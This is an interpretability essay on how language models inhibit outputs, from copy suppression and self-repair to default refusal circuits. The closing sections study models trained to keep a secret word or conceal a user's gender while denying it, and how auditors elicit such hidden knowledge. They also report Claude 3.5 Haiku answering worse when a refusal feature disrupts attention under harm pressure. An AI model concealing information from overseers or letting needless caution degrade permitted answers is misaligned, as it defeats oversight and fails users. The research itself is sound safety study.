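McDougall and colleagues found that head 10.7 makes GPT-2 small less overconfident, whereas most heads make it more overconfident. (They also write that removing the head makes the model underconfident, which contradicts this finding and is probably a slip.) They caution that the better calibration may be a side effect, and that the head may have developed to correct crude copying by earlier layers.

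They also considered whether such heads exist because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to read and predict tokens, which encourages it to repeat the current token. This can't be the whole explanation, because they also found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models, which use separate matrices.

### How suppression distorts ablation scores

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, even though these heads write the right name. Later components had made up for most of the loss through self-repair.

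Copy suppression accounts for part of this. Once the name movers stop predicting "Mary", the negative heads have less to suppress, so they stop pulling "Mary" down. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives a simple example. An early component adds x to a logit, and a later one subtracts 0.7x in response. If we remove the early component, the later one's effect may disappear too, in which case the logit falls by only 0.3x rather than x.

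McDougall and colleagues measured how much each later head's contribution to the logit difference changed after they removed the name movers. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total change. Other heads, known as backup heads, attend less to a name while the name movers are copying it. When the name movers are removed, the backup heads attend to the name more and copy it themselves.

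Self-repair can also make an inhibitory head's effect look smaller than it is when we remove the head. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 both suppress copying. If we remove head 10.7, head 11.10 more strongly suppresses a token that head 10.7 had suppressed, so the token's logit rises by less than head 10.7 had lowered it.

The ablation result is still correct as a total effect, but it is misleading as a measure of the component's direct contribution. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, separate the two with a simple sum:

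fall in logit difference = contribution removed − suppression released − backup response − change from final rescaling

When the ten heads that contributed most to retrieving the right name were removed from GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model, the rest of the network made up for 0.97 logits of the resulting drop. Weaker suppression accounted for 0.32 of this, the backup response for 0.51, and the rescaling step before the output for the remainder.

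### Is the model repairing itself?

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that ablation reveals an opposition that was already in the network, not a reaction to damage as the term "self-repair" suggests.

They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as the models judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. Other units opposed the verdict in normal operation. As the researchers gradually weakened the signal in the main neurons, each unit's contribution changed along a nearly straight line:

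contribution = c + γλ

At λ = 1, the main neurons have their normal values. At λ = 0, they carry no information about whether the statement is true, and at λ = −1, they have the values for the opposite answer. The constant c is the unit's contribution when λ = 0. A unit with a negative slope γ is a counterweight: it pushes against the main neurons' signal, and pushes less as that signal weakens. Of the 81 units tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. This proportion may not be typical, because Ahmad and colleagues chose units that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity.

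On this account, the usual ablations remove an uncontrolled amount of signal. Suppose a main neuron's activation is 4 for a true statement and 2 for the matching false one. The neutral value is 3, so setting the neuron to 0 corresponds to λ = −3. This removes the signal for "true" and also pushes the neuron well past its value for "false". A counterweight with c = 0 and γ = −1 contributes −1 in normal operation and +1 at λ = −1. At λ = −3 it would contribute even more, although the line flattens out at such extreme values. A researcher could mistake this increase for a backup mechanism that switches on when the neuron fails.

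The straight lines are good evidence against a sudden switch in these cases. But Ahmad and colleagues go too far when they offer this as the single explanation of self-repair, because their evidence comes from one true-or-false task and from seven heads in GPT-2 small's name task.

A component's importance depends on which other components are still working. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) therefore removes a main circuit first, then looks for components that have become important. A test of the intact model would miss these components.

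### What changes in larger models

Gupta and colleagues also compared six Pythia models of different sizes, all trained on the same data. In the smallest, with 410 million parameters, the copy suppression heads lowered the logit difference by about 25% of its final value. In the largest, with 12 billion, the figure was about 5%.

This greatly changes the result of an ablation. The next table shows how much the logit difference fell when the researchers removed a similar amount of support for the right name from each model. They then repeated the test with some of the later heads held at their original outputs, so those heads couldn't respond.

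| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Support removed | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Fall when all later components can respond | −0.07 | 0.58 |
| Fall with backup heads held fixed | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| Fall with backup and suppression heads held fixed | 0.73 | 1.02 |

In the small model, the first fall is negative, which means removing the heads slightly improved the result. An ordinary ablation test would therefore make heads that support the right name look like inhibitors. Most of their support becomes visible when the later heads are held fixed.

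The difference may arise because small models overshoot. In the four smaller models, the middle layers favoured the right name more strongly than the final output did, so later suppression may have been correcting an excess. The two largest models showed no such excess. However, Gupta and colleagues counted only two suppression heads in each model. If larger models spread suppression over more heads, the 5% figure is too low.

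Negative contributions are still very common in larger models. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, added up the direct contributions to the predicted token in 18 models with up to 7 billion parameters. The median total against the token was seven times the net total, so each logit of net support was the result of about 8 logits in favour and 7 against.

Most of this opposition doesn't seem to be evidence against the token. In the model that Oskin studied most closely, eight components still produced the same prediction when everything else at that position was set to zero. Oskin attributes most of the remaining activity to carrying information between layers and keeping it organised. A negative direct contribution alone is therefore weak evidence that a component's function is to suppress something. The evidence for suppression is much stronger for head 10.7, because its weights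 and its behaviour on real text both support it.

### Copying develops before suppression

The two-name task also shows how the sign of an effect can reverse during training. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) tested Pythia models saved at different stages of training. Early on, the models preferred the wrong name. After 2,000 steps, Pythia-160M favoured the right name only 32% of the time, and its average logit difference was −0.75. Meanwhile, its predictions on ordinary text were steadily improving.

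At this stage, the model had learned to copy the repeated name but not to suppress it. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced the outputs of the copying heads with averages from sentences without a repeated name, the logit difference rose by 0.80. In the fully trained model, another head attends to the second "John" and lowers its logit. The share of that head's attention on the second "John" rose from less than 1% at step 2,000 to 85% at step 3,000.

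Unlike GPT-2's negative name movers, this head lowers the wrong name's logit, which raises the logit difference and helps the model pick the right name.

Replacing the model's internal state at the second "John" with its state from a sentence that had "Alice" there raised the logit difference by 0.95 at step 2,000, from −0.75 to 0.20. At the end of training, the same replacement lowered it by 4.12, from 3.79 to −0.33. Replacing the state with random numbers of the same overall size had almost the same effects, so the changes came from disrupting the original state rather than from inserting "Alice".

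The repetition of "John" harmed the early model but was essential to the finished one. The same reversal occurred in Pythia models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters and in OLMo-1B, a model from another family. A negative effect measured in one version of a model may not stay negative after further training.

They then copied the suppressing head's final parameters into the early model and left everything else unchanged:

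| Model | Logit difference before | Logit difference after | Share of the gap to the final model closed | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | −0.75 | 0.85 | 35.3% | 69% |
| Pythia-410M | −0.70 | 1.88 | 67.9% | 89% |
| Pythia-1B | −0.54 | 0.98 | 40.5% | 81% |

This is unusually direct evidence of inhibition because the experiment adds the suppressing head to a model that lacked it, instead of only removing it. Other components that changed during training presumably account for the rest of the gap. The experiments don't explain why copying develops first.

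### When the prompt forbids the right answer

A model may also lower the odds of the right answer because the prompt forbids it. In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) told Llama-2 chat models to complete facts truthfully without using a certain word. For instance, a model had to complete "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of" without saying "California". On average, forbidding the right answer cut its odds by a factor of more than 1,000 compared with forbidding a wrong one.

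They divided the 7-billion-parameter model into 1,057 components: 1,024 attention heads, 32 feed-forward layers (which process each token separately) and the initial embedding. They then took components' outputs from prompts that forbade the right answer and inserted them into prompts that forbade a wrong one. Inserting the outputs of the 35 most important components (28 heads and 7 feed-forward layers) suppressed the right answer as strongly as inserting all 1,057. The same test took 36 and 34 components in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, respectively.

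These experiments measured only direct effects on the answer. Other components may be needed to tell these 35 what to suppress.

The 35 components did not share one simple method. The most important head gave 57% of its attention to the forbidden word, while another gave it only 0.04%. The suppressing heads generally attended more to the forbidden word when it was also the answer the model predicted. This resembles copy suppression, but the researchers could not fully explain the attention mechanism of even one head.

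They did find that the heads could wrongly suppress a correct answer that the prompt had not forbidden. When the prompt forbade the irrelevant word "floor", the model completed the Golden Gate Bridge sentence with "California" 96.3% of the time. When they changed the opening of the prompt to "You are an obedient assistant from California", the probability fell to 17.7%, and the top answer became "San Francisco". Restoring the strongest suppressing head's normal output made "California" the top answer again, at 37.3%.

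In more recent work, attention has been a poor guide to whether suppression succeeds. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) found that when a model was told not to say a particular word, the word's average share of attention was 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) found that telling a model to avoid a concept slightly reduced average attention to it but made a few heads in the middle layers attend to it more.

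Current models still have trouble with a related task. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When the models had answered the original question correctly, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same answer to the negated version 52% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 40% of the time.

To find out why, Yoon and colleagues examined smaller open models, mainly Gemma 3 12B. One of its heads normally helps to retrieve the original answer, "Madrid", by attending to words such as "Spain". This head's attention to those words fell from 36% to 9% when the model handled "not" successfully, but only from 38% to 17% when it failed. Certain neurons also promoted a favoured alternative, such as "Paris".

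The retrieval head steers the model away from "Madrid" mostly by supporting that answer less. A search for components with negative contributions could therefore miss the head, but comparing the question with and without "not" reveals the change. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) also found that attention layers in the middle of a model promoted the new answer more often than they suppressed the original one. The tests of GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 covered only their answers, so they don't show whether those models use the same mechanism.

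### Neurons that lower confidence in every answer

Some neurons lower a model's confidence in its answer without pushing against any particular token. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* how these entropy neurons spread probability more evenly over the possible tokens.

Before a model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. An entropy neuron adds a large vector in a direction that has almost no effect on any logit. This makes the stream larger, so the division shrinks the parts that determine the logits.

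Suppose three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0, and an entropy neuron doubles the size of the stream. The logits become 2, 1 and 0. The top token's probability falls from 0.87 to 0.67, but the order of the tokens stays the same.

The usual way of splitting a logit among components misses this because it treats the final rescaling as fixed. To detect it, Stolfo and colleagues twice replaced each neuron's activation with its average, once letting the rescaling change and once holding it fixed. The two results were very different for six entropy neurons in GPT-2 small, but not significantly different for 100 randomly chosen neurons. They also found entropy neurons in several other models, the largest being Llama-2 7B.

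They also found token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. These neurons move the model's predictions towards or away from token frequencies. The right answer may therefore lose probability because it is rare, whatever the prompt contains.

Like the negative heads, neurons that lower confidence make predictions worse when the model is right and better when it is wrong. In the example with three tokens, the entropy neuron also reduces the logit difference between the top two from 2 to 1. Someone who measured only that difference might conclude that the neuron specifically promotes the second token, although its effect isn't specific to either one.

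## How can a feature shape an answer by staying inactive?

A feature can shape an answer by staying inactive if it would otherwise have pushed the model towards a different one. Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that make it say it can't answer a question, and they seem to be active by default. The model can tell a user which sport Michael Jordan plays partly because other features turn these off. A list of the features that were active when it said "Basketball" would leave out the ones that had been turned off.

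### What an attribution graph leaves out

Ameisen and colleagues build an attribution graph in four steps:

1. They train the network that imitates part of the model, which is called a transcoder. Their largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token.
2. They run the model on one prompt and record the active features. They also record the attention patterns, the rescaling factors and the transcoder's errors, and treat all of these as constants.
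3. They work backwards from the answer's logit to find how much each active feature, input token and error contributed to it. They then do the same for the active features themselves.
4. They prune the graph, which typically removes about nine in ten of its nodes.

A link's strength is proportional to its source's activation, so the links from an inactive feature to everything after it are zero. The links into an inactive feature can be large, but the graph omits them along with the feature.

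In a simplified example with made-up numbers, each unit of a "can't answer" feature's activation adds 3 to the logit of "I", the first word of "I apologize".

| | Unknown person | Known person |
|---|---|---|
| Input that is present for any question | +2 | +2 |
| Input from "known entity" features | 0 | −3 |
| Value before the activation function | 2 | −1 |
| Activation | 2 | 0 |
| Effect on the logit of "I" | +6 | 0 |

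The graph for the known person leaves out both the "can't answer" feature and the −3 link that turned it off, but without that link, the logit of "I" would rise by 6.

Pruning makes this worse. To rank the features, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every link, rescale the links into each feature so that they add up to 1, and multiply the links along every path to the logit. They keep the features that account for about 80% of the total influence. A negative link between two active features can survive this, but it counts the same as a positive link in the ranking. (They mention setting negative links to zero instead, which would remove inhibition from the ranking altogether.) In the example, the path from "known entity" to "I" runs through the "can't answer" feature, whose activation is zero, so the path adds nothing to the ranking even if someone adds that feature to the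 graph by hand.

One might hope to avoid the problem by studying the weights between features directly, since these don't depend on the prompt. But millions of features share the same residual stream, so many unrelated pairs have large weights by accident. Ameisen and colleagues filter these out by how often the two features are active together:

filtered weight = weight × average of (source activation × target activation) / average target activation

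If the source feature always turns the target off, the product of their activations is always zero, so a weight of −5 becomes 0. The formula gives the same score to two features that are never active together because they concern unrelated topics, such as tax law and frogs. The filter therefore removes the strongest inhibitors along with the accidental connections. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their filter does not handle inhibition well.

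### A refusal that is on by default

The best-known example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), which applied these graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model does not recognise the name Michael Batkin. When it continued the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the usual chat format, it guessed pickleball. When a user asked which sport he plays, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him.

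The graph for the apology contains two competing pathways. Features related to sport raise the logits of various sports, while a group of "can't answer" features raises the logit of "I", which the model outputs.

The "can't answer" features get some of their input from features for unfamiliar names, as one would expect. More surprisingly, they also get direct input from features that are active in almost any conversation between a user and the assistant. This suggests that the model refuses by default and that something has to cancel the refusal before the model can answer.

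Lindsey and colleagues then asked the same question about Michael Jordan, which the model answered correctly. To find out what suppressed the "can't answer" features, they built a graph that explained those features instead of the answer. All of them were inactive or weaker than before. Features related to Michael Jordan had activated features for known entities and known answers, which had negative links to the "can't answer" features.

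Steering experiments mostly supported this account. The last two rows of the table are about asking the model to name a paper by a particular researcher.

| Question about | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin | Raise "known answer" features | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Michael Jordan | Lower "known answer" features | Sometimes replies with words like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
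| Michael Jordan | Raise "unknown name" features | Not enough to cause a refusal |
| Josh Batson | Raise "known answer" features | Makes up an answer |
| Andrej Karpathy | Lower "known answer" features | Eventually refuses |

The first two rows are what we would expect if the "known answer" features inhibit the refusal. The prediction failed in the third row, possibly because the "known entity" features were still active in that experiment and the extra input wasn't enough to overcome them.

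Lindsey and colleagues also had to steer much harder than the features' normal activations would suggest, and they conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. I think the experiments are good evidence of the effect's direction but provide little evidence of how much of the refusal these features normally cancel. The case was also selected from their successes, as the graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

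### Hallucination as misplaced inhibition

The same circuit may explain some hallucinations, in which a model makes up an answer. When Lindsey and colleagues asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When they asked for one by Josh Batson, a less famous co-author of theirs, the model said it could not confidently name a paper.

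For Batson, none of the identified "known answer" features were active. For Karpathy, several were, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. The explanation is that Karpathy's name was familiar enough to turn off the refusal, even though the model could not recall a paper he had written. Once the refusal was off, the model produced a plausible guess.

On this account, the error occurs because the features that inhibit the refusal respond to whether the name is familiar, when they should respond to whether the model has the particular fact. An ordinary attribution for the word "ImageNet" would probably highlight "Karpathy" and "paper" as positive evidence. This would help explain why the model produced that title, but not why it produced a title instead of refusing.

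The intervention in the last row of the table supports the account, because lowering the "known answer" features made the "can't answer" features more active and eventually led to a refusal. However, this is one hallucination in one model. If the account is right, made-up answers should be especially common when a question asks for an obscure fact about a familiar name. Many such questions would have to be tested to see how many hallucinations the account explains.

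### Related evidence from Gemma

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found something similar in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity "known" if a model got at least two facts about it right and "unknown" if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the rest.

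For each sparse feature, they then computed a separation score:

score = share of unknown entities on which it is active − share of known entities on which it is active

They took each feature's lowest score across the four types of entity and chose the feature for which that score was highest, so that a feature specific to films would not be chosen. They found a "known entity" feature in the same way, with the subtraction reversed. The "unknown entity" feature was active on made-up names such as "Michael Joordan" and the film "20 Angry Men". The features that best separated known from unknown entities were in the middle layers.

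The next experiment steered the chat version of the model as it responded to 100 questions about unknown entities. In the 2-billion-parameter model, raising the "unknown entity" feature made the model refuse almost every time. Preventing every part of the model from writing in that feature's direction greatly reduced refusals, while raising the "known entity" feature reduced them only slightly. The effects were similar but weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

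This supports the broader claim that features for familiar and unfamiliar names control whether a model refuses. It gives less support to the specific claim that "known entity" features switch off a default refusal, because that intervention had the smallest effect. The steering was also very strong, with an added vector about twice the size of the whole residual stream.

Ferrando and colleagues did find inhibition, but in a different place. Some attention heads normally fetch facts about an entity from the position of its name. Raising the "unknown entity" feature made these heads attend to the name less. Here an active feature prevents the model from retrieving facts, whereas in Claude 3.5 Haiku the important feature stays off. Both mechanisms could easily exist in the same model.

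The features in this study came from autoencoders trained on the base version of Gemma, before its training as a chat assistant. They still controlled refusals in the chat version, which suggests that the later training used a distinction the model already had.

### Finding features that could have been active

Lindsey and colleagues found the suppressed features by comparing two prompts that differed in one important respect. They collected the features active in at least one of the prompts and checked which were active in only one. At a single token, this reduced the search from 30 million features to a few hundred.

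The drawback of comparing prompts is that someone has to choose the right pair. Comparing Michael Jordan with Michael Batkin reveals the "can't answer" features because only one of the names is familiar. Comparing Michael Jordan with Serena Williams would not, because the features would presumably be off for both. The second prompt therefore works much like a baseline in input attribution. Attribution graphs were supposed to let researchers explore without a hypothesis, and Ameisen and colleagues accept that comparing prompts gives up some of that advantage.

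As an alternative that needs no second prompt, they suggest removing the active features one at a time and seeing which inactive features come on. This would find any feature that is "one ablation away" from being active, but it could miss features with more than one inhibitor. The "can't answer" features might be an example, since both "known entity" and "known answer" features inhibit them.

Another option is to explain a feature's value before its activation function. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) does this for FLUX.1[schnell], a model that generates images from text. In the table above, this value is −1 for the known person, and it splits into +2 and −3 even though the activation is zero. So the graph can show why a chosen feature is off, but it still includes only active features as sources, and someone has to choose the inactive feature to explain.

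Using these graphs, Mazur and colleagues found a feature that is active on the word "dog" and has negative links to features for cats. They tested it by asking for pictures of dogs in 12 scenes, with three images of each. In all of the tests, they multiplied activations by a large negative number, which reverses a feature's effect and makes it much stronger:

- Reversing the suppressing feature alone produced no cats in 36 images.
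- Reversing the dog features alone removed the dog from 29 images but produced a cat in only one.
- Reversing both, less strongly, produced a cat in 13.

The first result doesn't refute the claim of inhibition. The dog features were still active, and removing an inhibitor does nothing by itself if the inhibited feature has no other source of input. The third result is weaker evidence than it looks, because multiplying an activation by −30 turns its inhibition of the cat features into strong excitation. The experiment therefore did more than remove the inhibition. It confirms the direction of the links but doesn't show that the feature normally keeps cats out of pictures of dogs. Mazur and colleagues also point out that the third test changed both the strength of the intervention and the number of features.

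### Dictionaries with negative activations

Standard sparse autoencoders allow only zero or positive activations. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) argue in *AbsTopK* that this splits opposites, such as male and female, into two separate features. They propose letting a single feature be positive for one and negative for the other.

A common type of autoencoder keeps only the k largest values, while AbsTopK keeps the k values largest in absolute size. If the values are 5, 2, −4 and 0.5 and k is 2, the common type keeps 5 and 2, and AbsTopK keeps 5 and −4.

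In one example from an AbsTopK autoencoder, a feature activates positively on "man" and negatively on "woman". AbsTopK autoencoders also reconstructed the internal states of four language models more accurately than standard autoencoders in most settings. The gains in steering were smaller. On HarmBench, a test that uses harmful requests, steering one layer of Qwen3-4B raised the safety score from 17.0 to 81.3 with AbsTopK, compared with 79.1 and 78.2 for two standard autoencoders.

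A negative activation usually does not mean the opposite of the feature's label. In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) trained a similar kind of autoencoder and had judges compare the two sides of each feature without knowing which method it came from. For every method tested, including AbsTopK, the judges could rarely name an opposition between the sides. Steering a feature up or down did, however, have opposite effects on the model.

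A likely reason is that sharing a feature saves space, even when its two sides are unrelated. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes a similar pattern in language model neurons. In a common design, a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, but the inputs that drive it strongly in each direction are almost unrelated, so the paper counts each neuron as two features. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) keeps only the largest positive values so that each feature has a single meaning.

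Even a perfect signed dictionary would not solve the problem of inactive features. A feature with a negative activation still adds the reverse of its usual direction to the residual stream, whereas the suppressed "can't answer" feature adds nothing. Signed activations may help when a model represents two alternatives as opposite directions, but they don't make it easier to find a feature that another feature suppresses to zero.

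### Inhibition that acts on attention

Standard attribution graphs can also miss inhibition between active features, because they treat attention patterns as fixed. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, which the model correctly answers with "B". The graph shows that the model copied "B" from the list of options, but not why it attended to that option instead of the others.

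Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a way to explain this. When a head decides where to attend, it compares the current position (the query) with each available position (the keys) and gives each key a score. Softmax then turns these scores into shares of attention. If we write the query and key as sums of sparse features, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

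attention score = sum of (query feature's activation × key feature's activation × weight for the pair) + terms for constants and errors

A pair of features with a negative weight lowers the score. For the war question, the important pair was positive. A feature at the end of the prompt, indicating that a multiple-choice answer is needed, interacts with a "correct answer" feature on the option "1945". This draws the head's attention to that option.

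The method includes negative pairs, but researchers still have to find the important ones by hand. A position can lose attention simply because another position's score rises, so the scores don't completely explain the attention pattern. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) presents a related method that splits the comparison between queries and keys into a few interpretable parts.

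Anthropic's researchers used this approach to study what they call harm pressure, and published the results as preliminary work in *Circuits Updates* (2025). Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 of their questions, each of which had two possible answers. When they added a statement to each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%.

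With two options, that is about what one would get by guessing. So the accuracy alone can't tell us whether the model still represented the right answer internally. The researchers tested three explanations:

1. **The model no longer represents the right answer as correct.** This was mostly wrong. The "correct answer" feature was weaker than before, but it was still more active on the right answer than on the wrong one in about 93% of cases.
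2. **The heads select the right answer, and a later layer reverses the choice.** This was also wrong, because the heads that normally select the answer often attended to the wrong option.
3. **Features related to refusal interfere with those heads.** The evidence supported this one.

One feature is active in ordinary conversations when the model detects harm in a request and offers a safer alternative, so the researchers call it "refuse and redirect". Steering it downwards raised accuracy from 48.1% to 93%. Changing it only in the queries of some middle-layer attention heads had the same result, which is good evidence that it acts through attention.

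The "refuse and redirect" feature had a strongly negative interaction with features that detect harmful phrases, at 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. It doesn't oppose the "correct answer" feature. The researchers found a negligible interaction between those two in one of the heads that select answers.

This can still hide the right answer. Suppose, using made-up scores, that a head gives the right answer a 3 and the wrong one a 1. Under harm pressure, the harm feature is active on the right answer, and its interaction with "refuse and redirect" subtracts 2.5, lowering that answer's score to 0.5.

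| Situation | Score of right answer | Score of wrong answer | Right answer's share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harmful intent | 3 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Harmful intent | 0.5 | 1 | 0.38 |
| Harmful intent, "refuse and redirect" set to zero | 3 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Harmful intent, harm feature added to wrong answer | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.88 |

The "correct answer" feature contributes the same amount in every row. The head's attention shifts away from the right answer because of something else at the same position.

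The last row corresponds to a real experiment, in which raising the harm feature on the wrong answer increased accuracy to 81%. This follows from the mechanism, though it seems odd that making an option look more harmful should improve the model's answers. The simple picture also predicts that lowering the harm feature on the right answer should restore accuracy, but it did not do so consistently. Anthropic suggests that many features across several layers may represent harm, so lowering one is not enough. The account is also incomplete because parts of the model's state that the sparse features did not capture interacted with "refuse and redirect".

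The study does not establish where the behaviour comes from. Before it was trained as an assistant, the base model still answered every question correctly when the harmful statements were present. The researchers also found that "refuse and redirect" interacts negatively with a feature for lists of medical symptoms, which may help explain why the model tells users to see a doctor instead of offering a diagnosis.

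A graph with fixed attention would miss this inhibition. For a question where the model wrongly chose "A", it would show that information about "A" reached the output, but not why attention to "B" was low. The usual steering experiments, which also hold attention fixed, would miss it too, because lowering "refuse and redirect" could not restore the head's attention to "B".

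## What can an overseer infer when a model steers away from something?

An overseer can infer very little from the steering alone. Suppose an overseer finds that the later layers of a language model lower the logit of "gold" during a conversation, and that interventions confirm the inhibition. The model may be hiding the word from the user, but it may also be avoiding a needless repetition or following an instruction. To tell these explanations apart, the overseer has to change the circumstances and see when the suppression stops.

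### Five explanations for the same signal

| Explanation | Why "gold" goes down | What would favour this explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | The model was about to repeat the word too confidently | The same suppression occurs on ordinary text and improves predictions on average |
| Instruction | The prompt forbids the word | The suppression ends when one deletes the instruction, and moves to "silver" when the prompt forbids "silver" instead |
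| Safety refusal | The request looks harmful | The suppression ends when the same question comes with a harmless purpose |
| Concealment | The model gives someone the false impression that it lacks the information or did not use it | The model uses the information in other answers but denies having it, or withholds it only from certain people |
| Artefact | Nothing lowers the word in normal use | The sign changes with the replacement value, or steering in random directions has the same effect |

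Copy suppression in GPT-2 fits the first row, and harm pressure in Claude 3.5 Haiku fits the third.

When a model steers away from something, it may be both obeying one party and concealing information from another. In one of Anthropic's test scenarios, a company instructs the model to recommend sponsored products without telling users about the sponsorship. A model that complied would be doing both. An overseer therefore needs to ask whether the model is withholding information and from whom.

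Leaving something out of an answer is weak evidence of concealment because models do it so often. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 open models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a supposedly leaked answer key. Models chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested in 10,506 cases. In 55.4% of these, words related to the hint appeared in the model's written reasoning but not in its answer. Such words appeared in the answer but not in the reasoning in only 0.5%.

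The difference is partly due to length. The reasoning is usually much longer than the answer, so keywords such as "pattern" and "source" have more chances to appear there by accident. Young suggests that the rest is a by-product of training rather than intentional deception, since rewards for correct answers may teach a model to use a hint without mentioning it in the answer. Asking the model directly whether it had seen the leaked key would be more informative. If it had used the key and denied seeing it, concealment would be much more likely.

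### Models trained to keep a word secret

Methods for finding a model's secrets are hard to test unless the tester knows the secret. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) therefore trained 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B to play a version of the party game Taboo. Each copy learned to give hints about its own secret word, such as "smile", without saying it. The word never appeared in the training conversations, so the model had to infer it from the hints it was learning to give.

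The researchers tried two internal methods on the model's replies. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer, which gives the tokens the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. They averaged these probabilities over the reply and left out any words that appeared in it. The other method used a sparse autoencoder to find the most active features and matched them to words.

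They compared these with black-box methods, which use only the text that goes into and comes out of the model. Each method had ten attempts per model:

| Method | Found the word at least once | Correct over all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the word | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial prompts | 17.5% | 2.4% |
| Starting the reply with a phrase like "My secret word is" | 15% | 2% |
| The same, after three turns of the game | 70% | 57.5% |
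| Another language model guessing from the hints | 95% | 54.5% |
| Logit lens, best guess | 35% | 16.5% |
| Logit lens, best five guesses | 75% | 35% |
| Sparse features, best guess | 35% | 12% |
| Sparse features, best five guesses | 55% | 35% |

The internal methods were much better than asking for the word, but worse than having another model read the hints. The comparison with hints puts the internal methods at a disadvantage, because hints are meant to help someone guess the word and a model with a hidden goal would not offer any. But the internal methods also had an advantage that an overseer looking for an unknown secret would not have, because the researchers chose layer 32 after seeing that the secret word often appeared there.

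A few months later, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, tested whether internal evidence helps an auditor. The auditor was a smaller language model that read one exchange with a Taboo model and had one guess. These are its success rates, averaged over models with the words "gold", "moon" and "flag":

| What the auditor saw | User asked for a hint | User asked for the secret |
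|---|---|---|
| The exchange only | 42.1% | 1.1% |
| Also the top words from the logit lens | 84.0% | 4.1% |
| Also the words closest to the active sparse features | 84.7% | 2.9% |
| Also written descriptions of those features | 62.4% | 1.4% |

When the user asked for a hint, the logit lens doubled the auditor's success rate. As a control, the researchers applied the same method to the original Gemma model, which had no secret. The irrelevant words misled the auditor, and its success rate fell to 19.4%. The useful information must therefore have come from what the Taboo models had learned.

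When the user asked for the secret itself, almost no method worked. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse the request without accessing the secret, so it often doesn't represent the word while refusing. The best black-box method, which had the model write the user's next message, reached only 7.2%. Training had strongly suppressed the English word, and asking for it in another language improved the results noticeably.

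An earlier draft reported much better results for the internal methods. The researchers later realised that training only on the game had biased the models' internal states towards the secret word, even when the word was irrelevant. Adding ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data reduced this bias. The same bias may have inflated the first study's results.

### Representing a word and hiding it

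A high score on the logit lens shows that the model represents "gold", but any model that gives hints about gold has to do that, including one that would reveal the word when asked. The Taboo models also weren't really deceiving anyone, since in the training examples the model says openly that it has a secret word and can't reveal it.

A second group of models in the later study comes closer to concealment. They learned to answer as though the user were a woman, or in other copies a man, and to deny knowing the user's gender. For instance, a model might recommend the daily iron intake for women but say that it has no information about the user's gender. Three observations together support the claim that such a model conceals what it has learned:

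1. **It represents the information.** With only the exchange to read, the auditor guessed the gender correctly 50.5% of the time, about what one would expect by chance. Descriptions of the active sparse features raised this to 87.0%.
2. **It uses the information.** The models did far better than the original Gemma on questions whose right answer depended on the user's gender.
3. **It denies having the information.** An overseer can see this from the text.

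Internal methods helped only with the first of these, and they weren't the best way to extract the information. When the researchers started the model's reply with a phrase such as "The gender I've concluded for you is:", the auditor's success rate rose to 95.5%. The wording mattered, since the ten candidate phrases succeeded between 45% and 88% of the time on the questions used to choose among them.

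None of this identifies a mechanism that holds the information back. In one Taboo model, the logit lens showed a high probability for "smile" around layers 30 to 37, yet the model never wrote the word. The probability fell in later layers, which might be due to suppression. But a word's probability also falls when later layers raise the logit of whatever word comes next in the sentence.

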